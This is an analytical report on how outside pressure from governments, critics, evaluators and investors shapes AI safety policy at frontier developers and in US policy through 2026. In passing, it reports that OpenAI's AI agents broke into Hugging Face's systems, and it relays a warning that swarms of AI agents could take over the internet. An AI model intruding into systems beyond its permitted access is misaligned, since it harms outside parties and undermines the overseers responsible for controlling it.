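# How outside criticism and advice affect the positions of governments and companies on AI safety

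## What counts as outside pressure, and what counts as a response?

Outside pressure on AI safety is the criticism, advice, ratings, threats and inducements that governments and AI companies get from people who do not control their decisions. It is mostly meant to change how those governments and companies handle the dangers of AI, such as whether they test a model before release, what they do if the tests go badly, and which laws governments pass. Political scientists have studied similar pressure for decades in disputes over sanctions, human rights and the environment. Most of the AI cases date from 2023 or later.

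The target of outside pressure, whether a government or a company, can change its words or its conduct. In November 2023, at a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park, four large AI developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's testing body that access. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, changed its conduct in August 2026, when it paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. This was its first pause in development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Whether critics influenced the pause is a separate question. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct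 reaction" to the break-in, but in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* it listed the break-in as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

A target's stated position is what it publicly says it believes, supports or will do. Its practice is what it actually does. A concession is a specific change in the direction the target's critics asked for.

### Who presses, and by what means

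International bodies, other governments, scientists, campaigners, journalists, courts, customers, investors and employees all put pressure on AI developers, and most of them put pressure on governments too. Employees count as outsiders because they work for the company but don't necessarily make its decisions. An engineer who objects to a release, for example, may have no vote on it. A demand from an investor with a controlling stake is an instruction, because that investor can make the decision. A lawsuit is pressure until the court rules, and a bill is pressure until it becomes law, after which the target must comply.

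Private advice is the least visible form of outside pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), and its American counterpart have examined models before release and found faults that the developers then fixed. Public criticism becomes naming and shaming when the critic tries to make the target change by identifying it as breaking a norm. A rating does much the same with a number. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

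Legal action, threats and inducements go further, because they attach a penalty or a reward to the target's answer. They work only if the critic has leverage, meaning it can give or withhold something the target values, such as market access, contracts or an alliance. A bill can be a threat before anyone votes on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

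Outsiders can also press for fewer safeguards, as the US government did through its purchasing in 2025. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, a lawyers' guide to the policy, warned developers that they would have to adjust the guardrails on language models they sell to federal agencies to meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". Whether that makes a model less safe is arguable. But a more cautious large buyer would use the same method to ask for stronger guardrails, and a company that refuses such a request from either buyer is resisting outside pressure just as much as one that refuses to let in inspectors.

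### What critics ask developers for

Outside pressure on companies mainly targets frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a frontier developer if its systems are no more than a year behind the best. Demands on these companies tend to involve adopting a safety framework, making a commitment or accepting outside inspection.

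A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could open up new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests models, proposed the idea in 2023. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Developers can rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according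 to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. When Anthropic (2026) revised the policy, it put its plans for reducing risk into a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still drafts its own.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or court directly enforces. The White House obtained eight from AI companies, starting in 2023, on matters such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-made content. Britain and South Korea obtained another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at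 all. Wang and colleagues point out that such promises are weak because breaking one brings no penalty and often nobody is checking. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises in the British government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

An outside evaluator is an organization independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work. Brundage and colleagues separate evaluation, which measures what a model or a company does, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a more systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims, and can include both. Evaluators need confidential information that only the developer can provide, and developers can substantially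 influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public gets to read. When METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, it addressed this problem by stating publicly that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Inviting an evaluator in counts as giving way to outside pressure only if somebody was asking the developer to do it.

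### Seven responses

A critic might ask a developer to let an outside evaluator test every model before release. The developer's possible answers vary in how accommodating they are.

| Response | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Adopt | Lets the evaluator test every model before release |
| Concede in part | Allows tests of some models, or allows too little time for them |
| Change words only | Announces support for outside testing and carries on as before |
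| Ignore | Gives no answer and changes nothing |
| Deny | Replies that it already does enough, or that the critic has the facts wrong |
| Attack the critic | Questions the critic's motives or competence |
| Entrench | Rules out such tests, or ties itself more firmly to its old policy |

A single request can draw several of these responses. The Seoul promises had sixteen signatories at first and twenty later. Twelve then published frameworks. Two others made partial concessions at best. IBM summarized the governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a framework that covers only on-device AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework, so they have changed only their words so far.

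Ignoring criticism or advice is the hardest response to identify from outside. Eleven of the sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. But the scores were based only on what companies had published, so a company that protects its weights well without publishing anything about it would also score zero.

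Denials need checking too, since the target of the criticism may be right. In February 2026 safety experts claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required for its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and said this model had not shown that ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) covers the exchange. The two sides disagreed about how to read the rule, and a reader could agree with OpenAI's reading without thinking the rule is a good one.

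Targets of criticism often attack the critic and entrench at the same time. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. President Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were behind the warnings, but allowed that "we can put guardrails", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On the Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy' against* (2026). His public statements, at least, show entrenchment, meaning a firmer position after criticism than before it. Backlash is a broader term for any reaction in which pressure leaves the target, or its public, more opposed to what the critics wanted.

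### Did the pressure cause the change?

The number of cases in which pressure seems to have worked can fall sharply when someone checks them. The standard database on economic sanctions listed 40 successes among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 and kept five. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after they were threatened or imposed, and no more credible explanation existed. Of the other 35 cases, military force had settled 18, the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and he could not decide three. India in 1965, for example, had already chosen the farm policies that Washington was demanding, and Taiwan in 1976 promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but continued to do so.

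Pape's rule has critics. Baldwin, a political scientist, suggested that scholars in this debate were talking past one another because they used different concepts. He had earlier counted sanctions as a partial success even if they only harmed a target that refused to comply. Pape replied that sanctions could then never fail, and he is right if the question is whether the target changed. But his own rule is harsh, because it gives all the credit to the more credible cause when pressure and something else both push a target toward the same decision. The database had used a graded method, which scored the outcome and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4 each, multiplied the two scores, and counted 9 or more as a success. A complete victory (4) to which sanctions made a minor contribution (2) scores 8, so it does not count as a success. This method allows for mixed causes, which are common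 in AI cases, but the result depends heavily on one person's guess at how much the sanctions contributed. Pape's option of recording a case as "indeterminate" is worth keeping under either method.

Five tests help with the guess. Pape uses versions of the first three.

Pressure counts only if it came before the decision, which may have been made well before it was announced. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI adopted one the same year, so the Seoul summit of 2024 cannot have caused either, even though both companies kept the promise they made there. This test is easy to pass, because someone is almost always asking frontier developers for almost every safety measure, so nearly any improvement follows a request for it. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, faced the same problem with campaigners at environmental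 talks, and they count influence only where campaigners deliberately passed on information that changed what negotiators did.

*The reason the target gave.* Statements from the time of the decision are better evidence than later recollections, and internal papers are better evidence than press releases. Targets have reason to understate outside influence, since admitting they gave way invites more pressure, and to overstate it, since thanking a critic can be good publicity. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite by saying that tests for dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous, that the political climate was against regulation, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. This explanation is informative, but it is also the company's defence of a decision that others might call a retreat.

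A new law, an accident, a contract, a change of leadership or cost may explain a change in position better than outside pressure does. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown by telling the company heads to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic, since they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was attacking the critics, but liability is also a reasonable rival explanation and deserves the same checking as any other.

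*Comparable targets.* If similar companies or governments that faced no pressure made the same change, the pressure probably did little. This is hard to test in AI because there are few frontier developers and all of them hear the same complaints. In Wang and colleagues' scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked highest, and earlier signatories tended to score higher than later ones. But all sixteen companies had signed, so there is no unsigned company to compare them with, and a firm with a large safety staff might both sign early and score well. The researchers want companies to disclose what they did differently because of the promise.

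Some changes last only as long as outside attention does. Anthropic's framework has gone through nine versions since September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, so checking it on one date would reveal little about what happened to any one clause.

Timing alone can be very misleading, as in this invented case. On 3 March, a campaign group publishes an open letter asking a developer, Tarn, to let an outside evaluator test every model before release. Nobody at Tarn has proposed this before. On 20 March, the board votes to do it, and the campaigners announce a victory.

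The board's minutes then come out, and the only reason they record for the vote is that on 15 March Tarn's insurer had made independent testing a condition of renewing its cover. Two rivals with the same insurer bring in the same tests that spring, although the campaigners had not written to either of them. A third rival, which got the same letter as Tarn but has a different insurer, does nothing. The next year Tarn moves to an insurer without the condition and drops the tests, while the campaigners are still sending letters. On this evidence, the campaigners' announcement was wrong, though they made it honestly.

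The conclusion could change if the insurer's underwriters had added the condition because they read the open letter. The campaign would then have worked through a company with leverage that the campaigners lacked, and the evidence would be in the insurer's files instead of Tarn's. The two rivals would no longer count against the campaign either, because its letter would have influenced them in the same way.

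## When do governments accept foreign criticism, and when does it backfire?

There are too few frontier AI developers to compare one that faced pressure with a similar one that did not, but human rights diplomacy provides many more cases. Since 2008, every UN member has gone through a public review in which other governments recommend changes and the government under review announces which ones it supports. Political scientists have used tens of thousands of these responses, along with survey experiments on citizens, to study when foreign criticism wins a concession and when it provokes a backlash.

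### Why a friend's criticism counts for more

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, once worked for a human rights organization focused on women in Muslim-majority countries, and found that public condemnation often did harm there. She argues in her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* and in an interview with UChicago News that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between the critic and the target.

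Governments rely on one another for things such as security, trade and status, and condemning a partner puts those at risk. Terman's example is the reluctance of the United States to condemn Saudi Arabia over the death of Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, when the Saudis threatened to retaliate economically. A government therefore usually criticizes a friend only if it cares a great deal about the norm at stake, and even then it chooses its words carefully. Condemning a rival is much less risky. It also damages the rival's reputation and may please voters at home, so a government may do it whether or not it cares about the norm. As a result, rivals receive harsher and more inflammatory criticism than friends do.

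Officials in the target country know this, so they can assume that a rival would have condemned them anyway, and they learn little from its criticism. A friendly government takes a risk by speaking up, which suggests that it is sincere. If the target does nothing, the friendly government might also reduce its aid, weapons supplies or diplomatic support, and the target can work this out without an explicit threat.

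Terman also argues that people resent foreigners telling their country what to do, and that foreign condemnation makes them more nationalist and more hostile to human rights campaigners. In this theory, leaders gain support by defying the criticism and lose legitimacy by giving in. In *The shamer's dilemma*, a review of Terman's book, Conley Tyler (2026) explains that a politician who accepts a rival's demand risks appearing to kowtow to an enemy. Defying a rival is therefore easy, because it has few consequences abroad and is popular at home.

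Terman's evidence for backlash includes Uganda and Nigeria, where some observers reported more abuses against gay people after Western governments condemned both countries' attempts to criminalize homosexuality in 2014. But the campaigns for those laws could have encouraged the abuse even without foreign criticism, so the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism caused it.

The theory implies that governments condemn most freely where condemnation is least likely to work. One way around this is to persuade the target's friends to criticize it. Conley Tyler mentions a case from the book in which South Africa agreed to sponsor a resolution about another African country, on the assumption that this would have more effect than European sponsorship. Conley Tyler also points out that a government may condemn genocide without expecting the killers to stop, because it wants everyone else to know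 that the prohibition still stands.

### Anger and group identity

Terman's account is mostly about what governments stand to gain and lose, while Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, starts with emotions. Psychologists distinguish guilt, which people feel about something they did, from shame, which they feel about what they are. People can apologize and make amends for an act, but this is much harder when they are accused of being the wrong sort of person, and shamed people often become angry with the accuser, deny the accusation or hide what they are doing. Snyder extends this to nations because people get some of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. When foreigners condemn a widespread custom, people who identify strongly with the country may feel that the foreigners despise them personally.

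Local politicians and religious leaders can then present the custom as part of the nation's identity and recruit people to defend it. Snyder worries most that these defenders may build lasting movements and institutions, leaving the critics with a more entrenched opponent than they started with.

Snyder describes how British churches in the 1920s and 1930s tried to shame Kenyan parishioners into giving up female genital cutting. Jomo Kenyatta, the independence leader, used the campaign as an example of cultural imperialism. By the end of the century, the rate had fallen to 35% in the Kabare region, where the clergy discussed the practice with parishioners, but was still around 60% in Kigare, where they used shaming and excommunication. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two regions over many decades, and other differences between them could explain the gap. Research that Snyder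 cites found that mothers' income outside the home and access to world media were the strongest predictors of a woman's intention not to continue the practice.

The campaign against foot-binding in China went better. Snyder credits the Chinese nationalists who appealed to national pride by telling their compatriots that the practice made the country look backward. He expects criticism to work best when it comes from insiders or respected outsiders, concerns a specific act that the target can change, and leaves popular customs alone.

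Snyder and Terman would probably disagree about how a country responds when a close ally denounces a popular custom. Terman's theory implies that the government will take the ally seriously, whereas Snyder's implies that the public will be angry unless it already respects the ally. Both could be right about the same dispute, in which case ministers would want to concede but would fear the public's anger.

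### 41,066 recommendations

Terman and Erik Voeten tested the theory about friends and rivals on the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review. The review grew out of complaints about the Council's predecessor, a commission that, according to Secretary-General Kofi Annan, many states had joined to protect themselves from criticism or to criticize others. A government under review reports on its own record, and any other UN member may then make recommendations. The government must say which ones it supports, and it has four and a half years to act on them before its next review.

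Terman and Voeten grouped all 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, as recorded by the nonprofit UPR Info, into three levels by how much they demanded. Governments accepted 96% of the mildest, which offered praise or asked for something minor such as sharing best practices. They accepted 84% of the middle group, which encouraged general effort, and 56% of those that asked a government to change its behaviour.

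The researchers first looked at who criticized whom, measuring political closeness by how similarly two countries vote in the UN General Assembly. When a reviewing country was one standard deviation closer to the country under review (roughly how far a typical pair of countries lies from the average pair), it was more likely to speak, but its recommendations were milder by 0.13 on the three-level scale. Military allies' recommendations were milder by 0.04. These differences are small, but they can add up to a very soft review. At Tunisia's 2008 review, 64 governments spoke and more than 50 congratulated it. Japan, a donor, called Tunisia a model of democracy, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

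Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations at the most demanding level that came from a military ally of the country under review, which gave them plenty of cases to test whether governments listen more to friends. They compared recommendations on the same broad subject and at the same level of demand, and controlled for the fixed characteristics of each country, the year, shared region and the gap between the two countries' human rights records. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness between two countries raised the chance of acceptance by six percentage points, and by eight points among the most demanding recommendations.

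Suppose a government accepts 56 of 100 recommendations at the most demanding level, all from countries of average closeness. It would accept about 64 if the same recommendations came from countries one standard deviation closer, and about 48 if they came from countries one standard deviation more distant.

Accepting a recommendation is only a stated position, however. UPR Info found that two and a half years after a review, governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they had accepted and 19% of the others. At those rates, the government in the example would act on about 35 of the 100 recommendations from average critics (27 of the 56 it accepted and 8 of the 44 it didn't) and between 37 and 38 of the 100 from closer critics. Eight more acceptances would therefore lead the government to act on only two or three more recommendations.

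Even that is probably too generous. The 48% covers recommendations of every kind, including easy ones, and governments presumably tend to accept what they were already planning to do. If so, some of the gap between 48% and 19% would exist even if nobody had asked for a public answer. Terman and Voeten say that their findings can't show how the review affects human rights in practice.

The data also don't completely rule out a simpler explanation for the effect of friendship. Two recommendations on the same subject, with the same level of demand, can still differ a lot in how hard they are for the government to carry out. A friendly embassy may know which reforms a ministry has already drafted and recommend one of those. The government would then appear to defer to a friend that had only asked for something already planned, much as Washington demanded farm policies that India had already chosen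 in 1965. Comparing the same pair of countries over many reviews would help, but each pair appeared only once or twice.

The results for other kinds of tie were mixed. Governments were more likely to accept recommendations from countries that sold them arms, as the theory predicts. Military alliances had an effect only when the researchers left voting similarity out of the analysis. Aid had an effect in some versions of the analysis but not others, and it had no reliable effect on whether governments accepted the most demanding recommendations. The aid results are hard to explain if governments accept criticism because of what they could lose, since a poor country that depends on a donor has a lot to lose.

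The gap in acceptance between the mildest and the most demanding recommendations in the review was 40 points, against six or eight points for a standard deviation of closeness between governments. A friendly government asking for something hard will therefore often have less success than a more distant one asking for something easy. Terman told UChicago News that the critic matters as much as the criticism, or perhaps more, but these figures don't really support the "perhaps more". The subject also mattered. Among the most demanding recommendations, governments were 16 points more likely to accept those about women, children and trafficking than those on the study's baseline subject, and 12 to 14 points less likely to accept those about migration.

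### What happens to public opinion

Whether leaders gain by defying foreign critics depends on how their voters react, which survey experiments can test directly. Researchers describe the same situation to all respondents, add foreign criticism to the description for a randomly chosen group, and compare the two groups' answers.

Tingley and Tomz ran four such experiments on American adults for *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, three in autumn 2018 and one in January 2021. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States joined the Paris Agreement on climate change and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. Some then read that the government passed no new laws, some that it passed laws cutting emissions by 5%, and some that it made the full cut. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed. Everyone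 then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism lowered approval of the government by 22 points when it had made only a small cut. It hardly mattered when the government had kept its promise, or when it had done nothing, because most people already disapproved. Tingley and Tomz think people are ambivalent about half-measures and so are open to persuasion. Without criticism, a government could gain only nine points by making the full cut instead of the small one, but it could gain about 30 if foreigners would criticize it for falling short. Criticism lowered approval of the small cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

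The next two experiments, with 1,160 and 1,214 people, added a reply from the government. When the government said its critics were right, apologized and promised to do more, the 22-point loss shrank to 8. When it told other countries not to meddle and accused them of trying to hurt or control the United States, the loss shrank only to 16. Defiance raised support among Republicans and independents but lowered it further among Democrats. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders lose support by giving in, though the government in the experiment only had to promise to do better, and participants never learned whether it did.

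In the last experiment, with 2,878 people, Tingley and Tomz varied who the critics were. Approval of the 5% cut fell by 13 to 19 points whether the critics were allies, non-allies or both, and the differences between the three groups of critics were too small to be reliable.

*The Domestic Impact of International Shaming* (Koliev, Page and Tallberg, 2022) also found that criticism reduced support for government policy in Sweden, including among supporters of the governing parties. Criticism over human rights had more effect than criticism over climate change, and the effect was largest among people who already cared about those subjects and about international cooperation. Replies from the government seemed to soften the effect of criticism over climate change but made no difference on human rights.

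A backlash seemed more likely in Brazil, where then-president Jair Bolsonaro was presenting foreign concern about the Amazon as an attack on the country's sovereignty. Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin (2022), in *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming*, surveyed nationally representative samples of Brazilians. Williamson, in *How citizens’ nationalist sentiments shape responses to foreign climate criticism*, describes two experiments in January 2020 with roughly 2,000 people each. In one, people read that either an ally or an adversary had criticized Brazil over fires and deforestation. In the other, the critics were "other countries", and some people read that those countries had called the Amazon a common good belonging to all humanity. Everyone then rated a possible reply, such as staying silent, expressing regret, rejecting the criticism or continuing the behaviour that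 was criticized.

Strongly nationalist Brazilians were more likely than others to favour rejecting foreign criticism of their country's climate policy. Neither the identity of the critic nor the remark about humanity made a difference. Few people wanted Brazil to defy the criticism by abandoning its climate agreements, and New Security Beat's *Does Foreign Climate Shaming Lead to Nationalist Backlash?* reports that the vast majority of nationalists chose only to reject it. They wanted their government to attack the critic without hardening its own position.

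The clearest backlash among these experiments comes from China. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, notes that earlier experiments showed foreign criticism to people chosen at random, many of whom would never have come across it in ordinary life. So in June 2021 Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three articles they would like to read: one about American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, one about foreign students getting vaccinated in Guangzhou, or one about the declining appeal of monster movies. Whatever they chose, the survey then randomly gave them either the article on American criticism or the one about movies.

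About a third, 397 people, chose the criticism. Gruffydd-Jones had predicted that nationalists would seek it out, but they were less likely to choose it. Of those who chose it, 62% were more nationalist than average, compared with 74% of the rest. Reading the criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8, and it made them 5.2 points more likely to call China democratic. It barely changed their opinion of how the government had handled COVID-19. It also made them 5 to 6 points more supportive of independent inquiries into that response. The critics might have wanted this, though Gruffydd-Jones suggests that some people may have expected an inquiry to clear their country's name.

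These effects are small, and the sample was younger, more urban and better educated than China as a whole. But they suggest that leaders who want a backlash could create one by having state media show the criticism to everyone. The two-thirds who would otherwise have avoided it would become about 3 points more satisfied with the central government, raising the average by about 2 points. If only willing readers see the criticism, average satisfaction should hardly change.

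### Why the results differ

The researchers measured different things. Tingley and Tomz asked whether people approved of what the government had done, and approval fell clearly. Gruffydd-Jones asked about the government's handling of the pandemic, on which opinion barely changed, and separately about the government and country in general, on which opinion improved. An American who disliked the 5% cut might also have felt more patriotic after reading the criticism, but Tingley and Tomz didn't ask about that. Foreign criticism can therefore lower approval of a policy while raising general support for the government somewhat.

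The American experiments also had a baseline group that read no criticism, so the drop in approval measures the effect of criticism. As Williamson describes the Brazilian design, all participants read that someone had criticized Brazil, and the experiment randomly varied the critic, the wording, and the reply that participants rated. The results show how Brazilians want their government to respond to criticism, but not whether criticism made them more or less attached to Brazil's forest policy. The study is therefore weaker evidence against backlash than Spektor and colleagues take it to be.

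The subjects and the critics were different too. In the American vignette, a government fell short of a specific promise, the kind of discrete act that Snyder thinks critics can usefully point to. In the Chinese one, the US Secretary of State, representing a hostile power, blamed China for a global epidemic. Gruffydd-Jones chose this as the sort of criticism most likely to cause a backlash, and by 2021 most people in China had also had more than a year to make up their minds. The same article notes that experiments have generally found backlash where leaders had already told people to see foreign pressure as an attack on the nation, as in China and Israel.

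None of this explains why Americans and Brazilians reacted in the same way to allies and adversaries, when governments in the Universal Periodic Review did not. The most likely reason is that officials know what their country gets from an ally, while voters mostly don't think about it. If so, the friendship effect works through officials, and Terman's theory explains what governments do better than how their citizens feel. Voters may still react differently to criticism from foreigners than to criticism from their own people. Gruffydd-Jones cites a 2025 experiment by Abramson, Menon and Gitlin in which criticism from outside Israel made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights.

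### Applying this to AI

Neither these experiments nor the earlier ones that Gruffydd-Jones discusses included questions about a country's AI policy. Any claim about how governments or voters will react to foreign criticism over AI is therefore an inference from other subjects, which differ from AI in important ways.

The first difference is that few norms about AI are settled. Tingley and Tomz could tell people that the government had promised 25% and delivered 5%. In the Universal Periodic Review, critics can often appeal to treaties that the target has signed. The Seoul promises on dangerous AI models came from companies, and a government that refuses to mandate testing before release can reply that no agreed rule requires it to. Snyder cites research by Amanda Murdie that found international campaigns had more success against torture than on women's rights, because critics and targets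 agreed less about what women's rights should be. AI safety currently looks more like the women's rights case. The ambivalence that Tingley and Tomz describe could help critics, since people who haven't made up their minds about AI may be easier to persuade, but a leader who calls the critics hostile could persuade them too.

The second is the strategic stakes. Accepting a recommendation about child trafficking gives up nothing to a government's rivals, but a government may believe that slowing down its AI companies means giving up military and economic power. It could easily see that loss as worse than an ally's disapproval. Criticism from a rival would be even easier to dismiss than on human rights, because the rival really would benefit from the slowdown. Migration, where governments accepted far fewer demanding recommendations, may be a better guide to AI than the average across all subjects.

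Terman and Voeten expected arms buyers to listen to their suppliers more than suppliers listen to buyers, because buyers have more to lose. Governments that want the United States or China to be more careful with AI are usually in a similar position to arms buyers, because the countries with the most advanced AI are also the ones that others depend on.

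## Did outside pressure change the United States' position on AI safety?

American policy on AI safety reversed direction in January 2025 and moved partway back in 2026. Foreign governments wanted more or less the same things from Washington throughout, so their requests alone can't explain either change. The change of president explains the reversal. The move back followed a run of hacking incidents, and American companies influenced it far more than foreign leaders did. In May 2026 some of these companies got the White House to weaken a plan for testing models, but in September others helped persuade the White House to support outside audits.

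### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Joe Biden's executive order on AI is dated October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. At the summit, the United States, China and 26 other countries joined the EU in declaring that the most advanced models could pose substantial risks. TNW's *World-first AI safety deal exposes agenda set in Silicon Valley, critics say* quoted critics who thought people had deliberately exaggerated those risks, an objection Donald Trump later made too. The United States gave up nothing by signing, since it already had stronger rules. By July 2024, its AI Safety Institute was issuing guidelines on how developers could prevent misuse of their models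 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

Trump revoked Biden's AI policies on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office (Mondaq, *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*, 2026). At the Paris summit that February, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain complained that the text was vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security.

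The United States' refusal to sign the Paris declaration is weaker evidence about its position on AI safety than it looks. The declaration was mostly about access, openness and energy use, and did not call for model testing. Britain, which also refused to sign, wanted more in it about security.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States did join more than 80 countries in a closing declaration of voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told delegates that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The American position hadn't changed since Paris, but this declaration had no binding terms for the United States to object to.

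Comparing the two presidents is about as close to a controlled test as this subject gets, because the country, its allies and the series of summits were the same. Biden had adopted what the allies wanted before they met to ask for it, while Trump refused to sign a less demanding declaration.

### From 90 days to 30

By spring 2026 some of Trump's own officials were talking publicly about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. In May the White House drafted an order on testing such models and invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by people including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly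 called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on the American lead over China.

The president signed a revised order on June 2. He told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies to design a classified test of how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had asked for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final limit was therefore much closer to their request than to the draft.

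The United States' stated position hardly changed. Trump opened the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* by crediting American success partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and both versions of the order rule out compulsory licences or advance permission. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was glad Trump had "finally acknowledged AI poses a real threat" but said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, said the order was not really voluntary and expected officials to use it to gain control over what AI companies do.

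Thierer's view got some support within weeks. That June the government banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. It had to use export control law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel entirely free to refuse a 30-day review.

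The White House settled the terms of the reviews in August but didn't publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a meeting that month with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by early October the Commerce Department's process had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So in practice, the government had started moving toward pre-release testing three months before foreign leaders jointly asked for it.

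### The calls of September 2026

In July, staff at AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in a long essay that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked the companies to slow down together and give independent evaluators complete access, and he wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian ones, including China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft backed him to varying degrees. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, thought the fears were overblown.

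Trump called the danger a "hoax" in a live phone call with Huang on September 14. He asked when industry leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. He also wrote that his administration already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that he vowed on September 19 to prevent the "destruction" of the industry.

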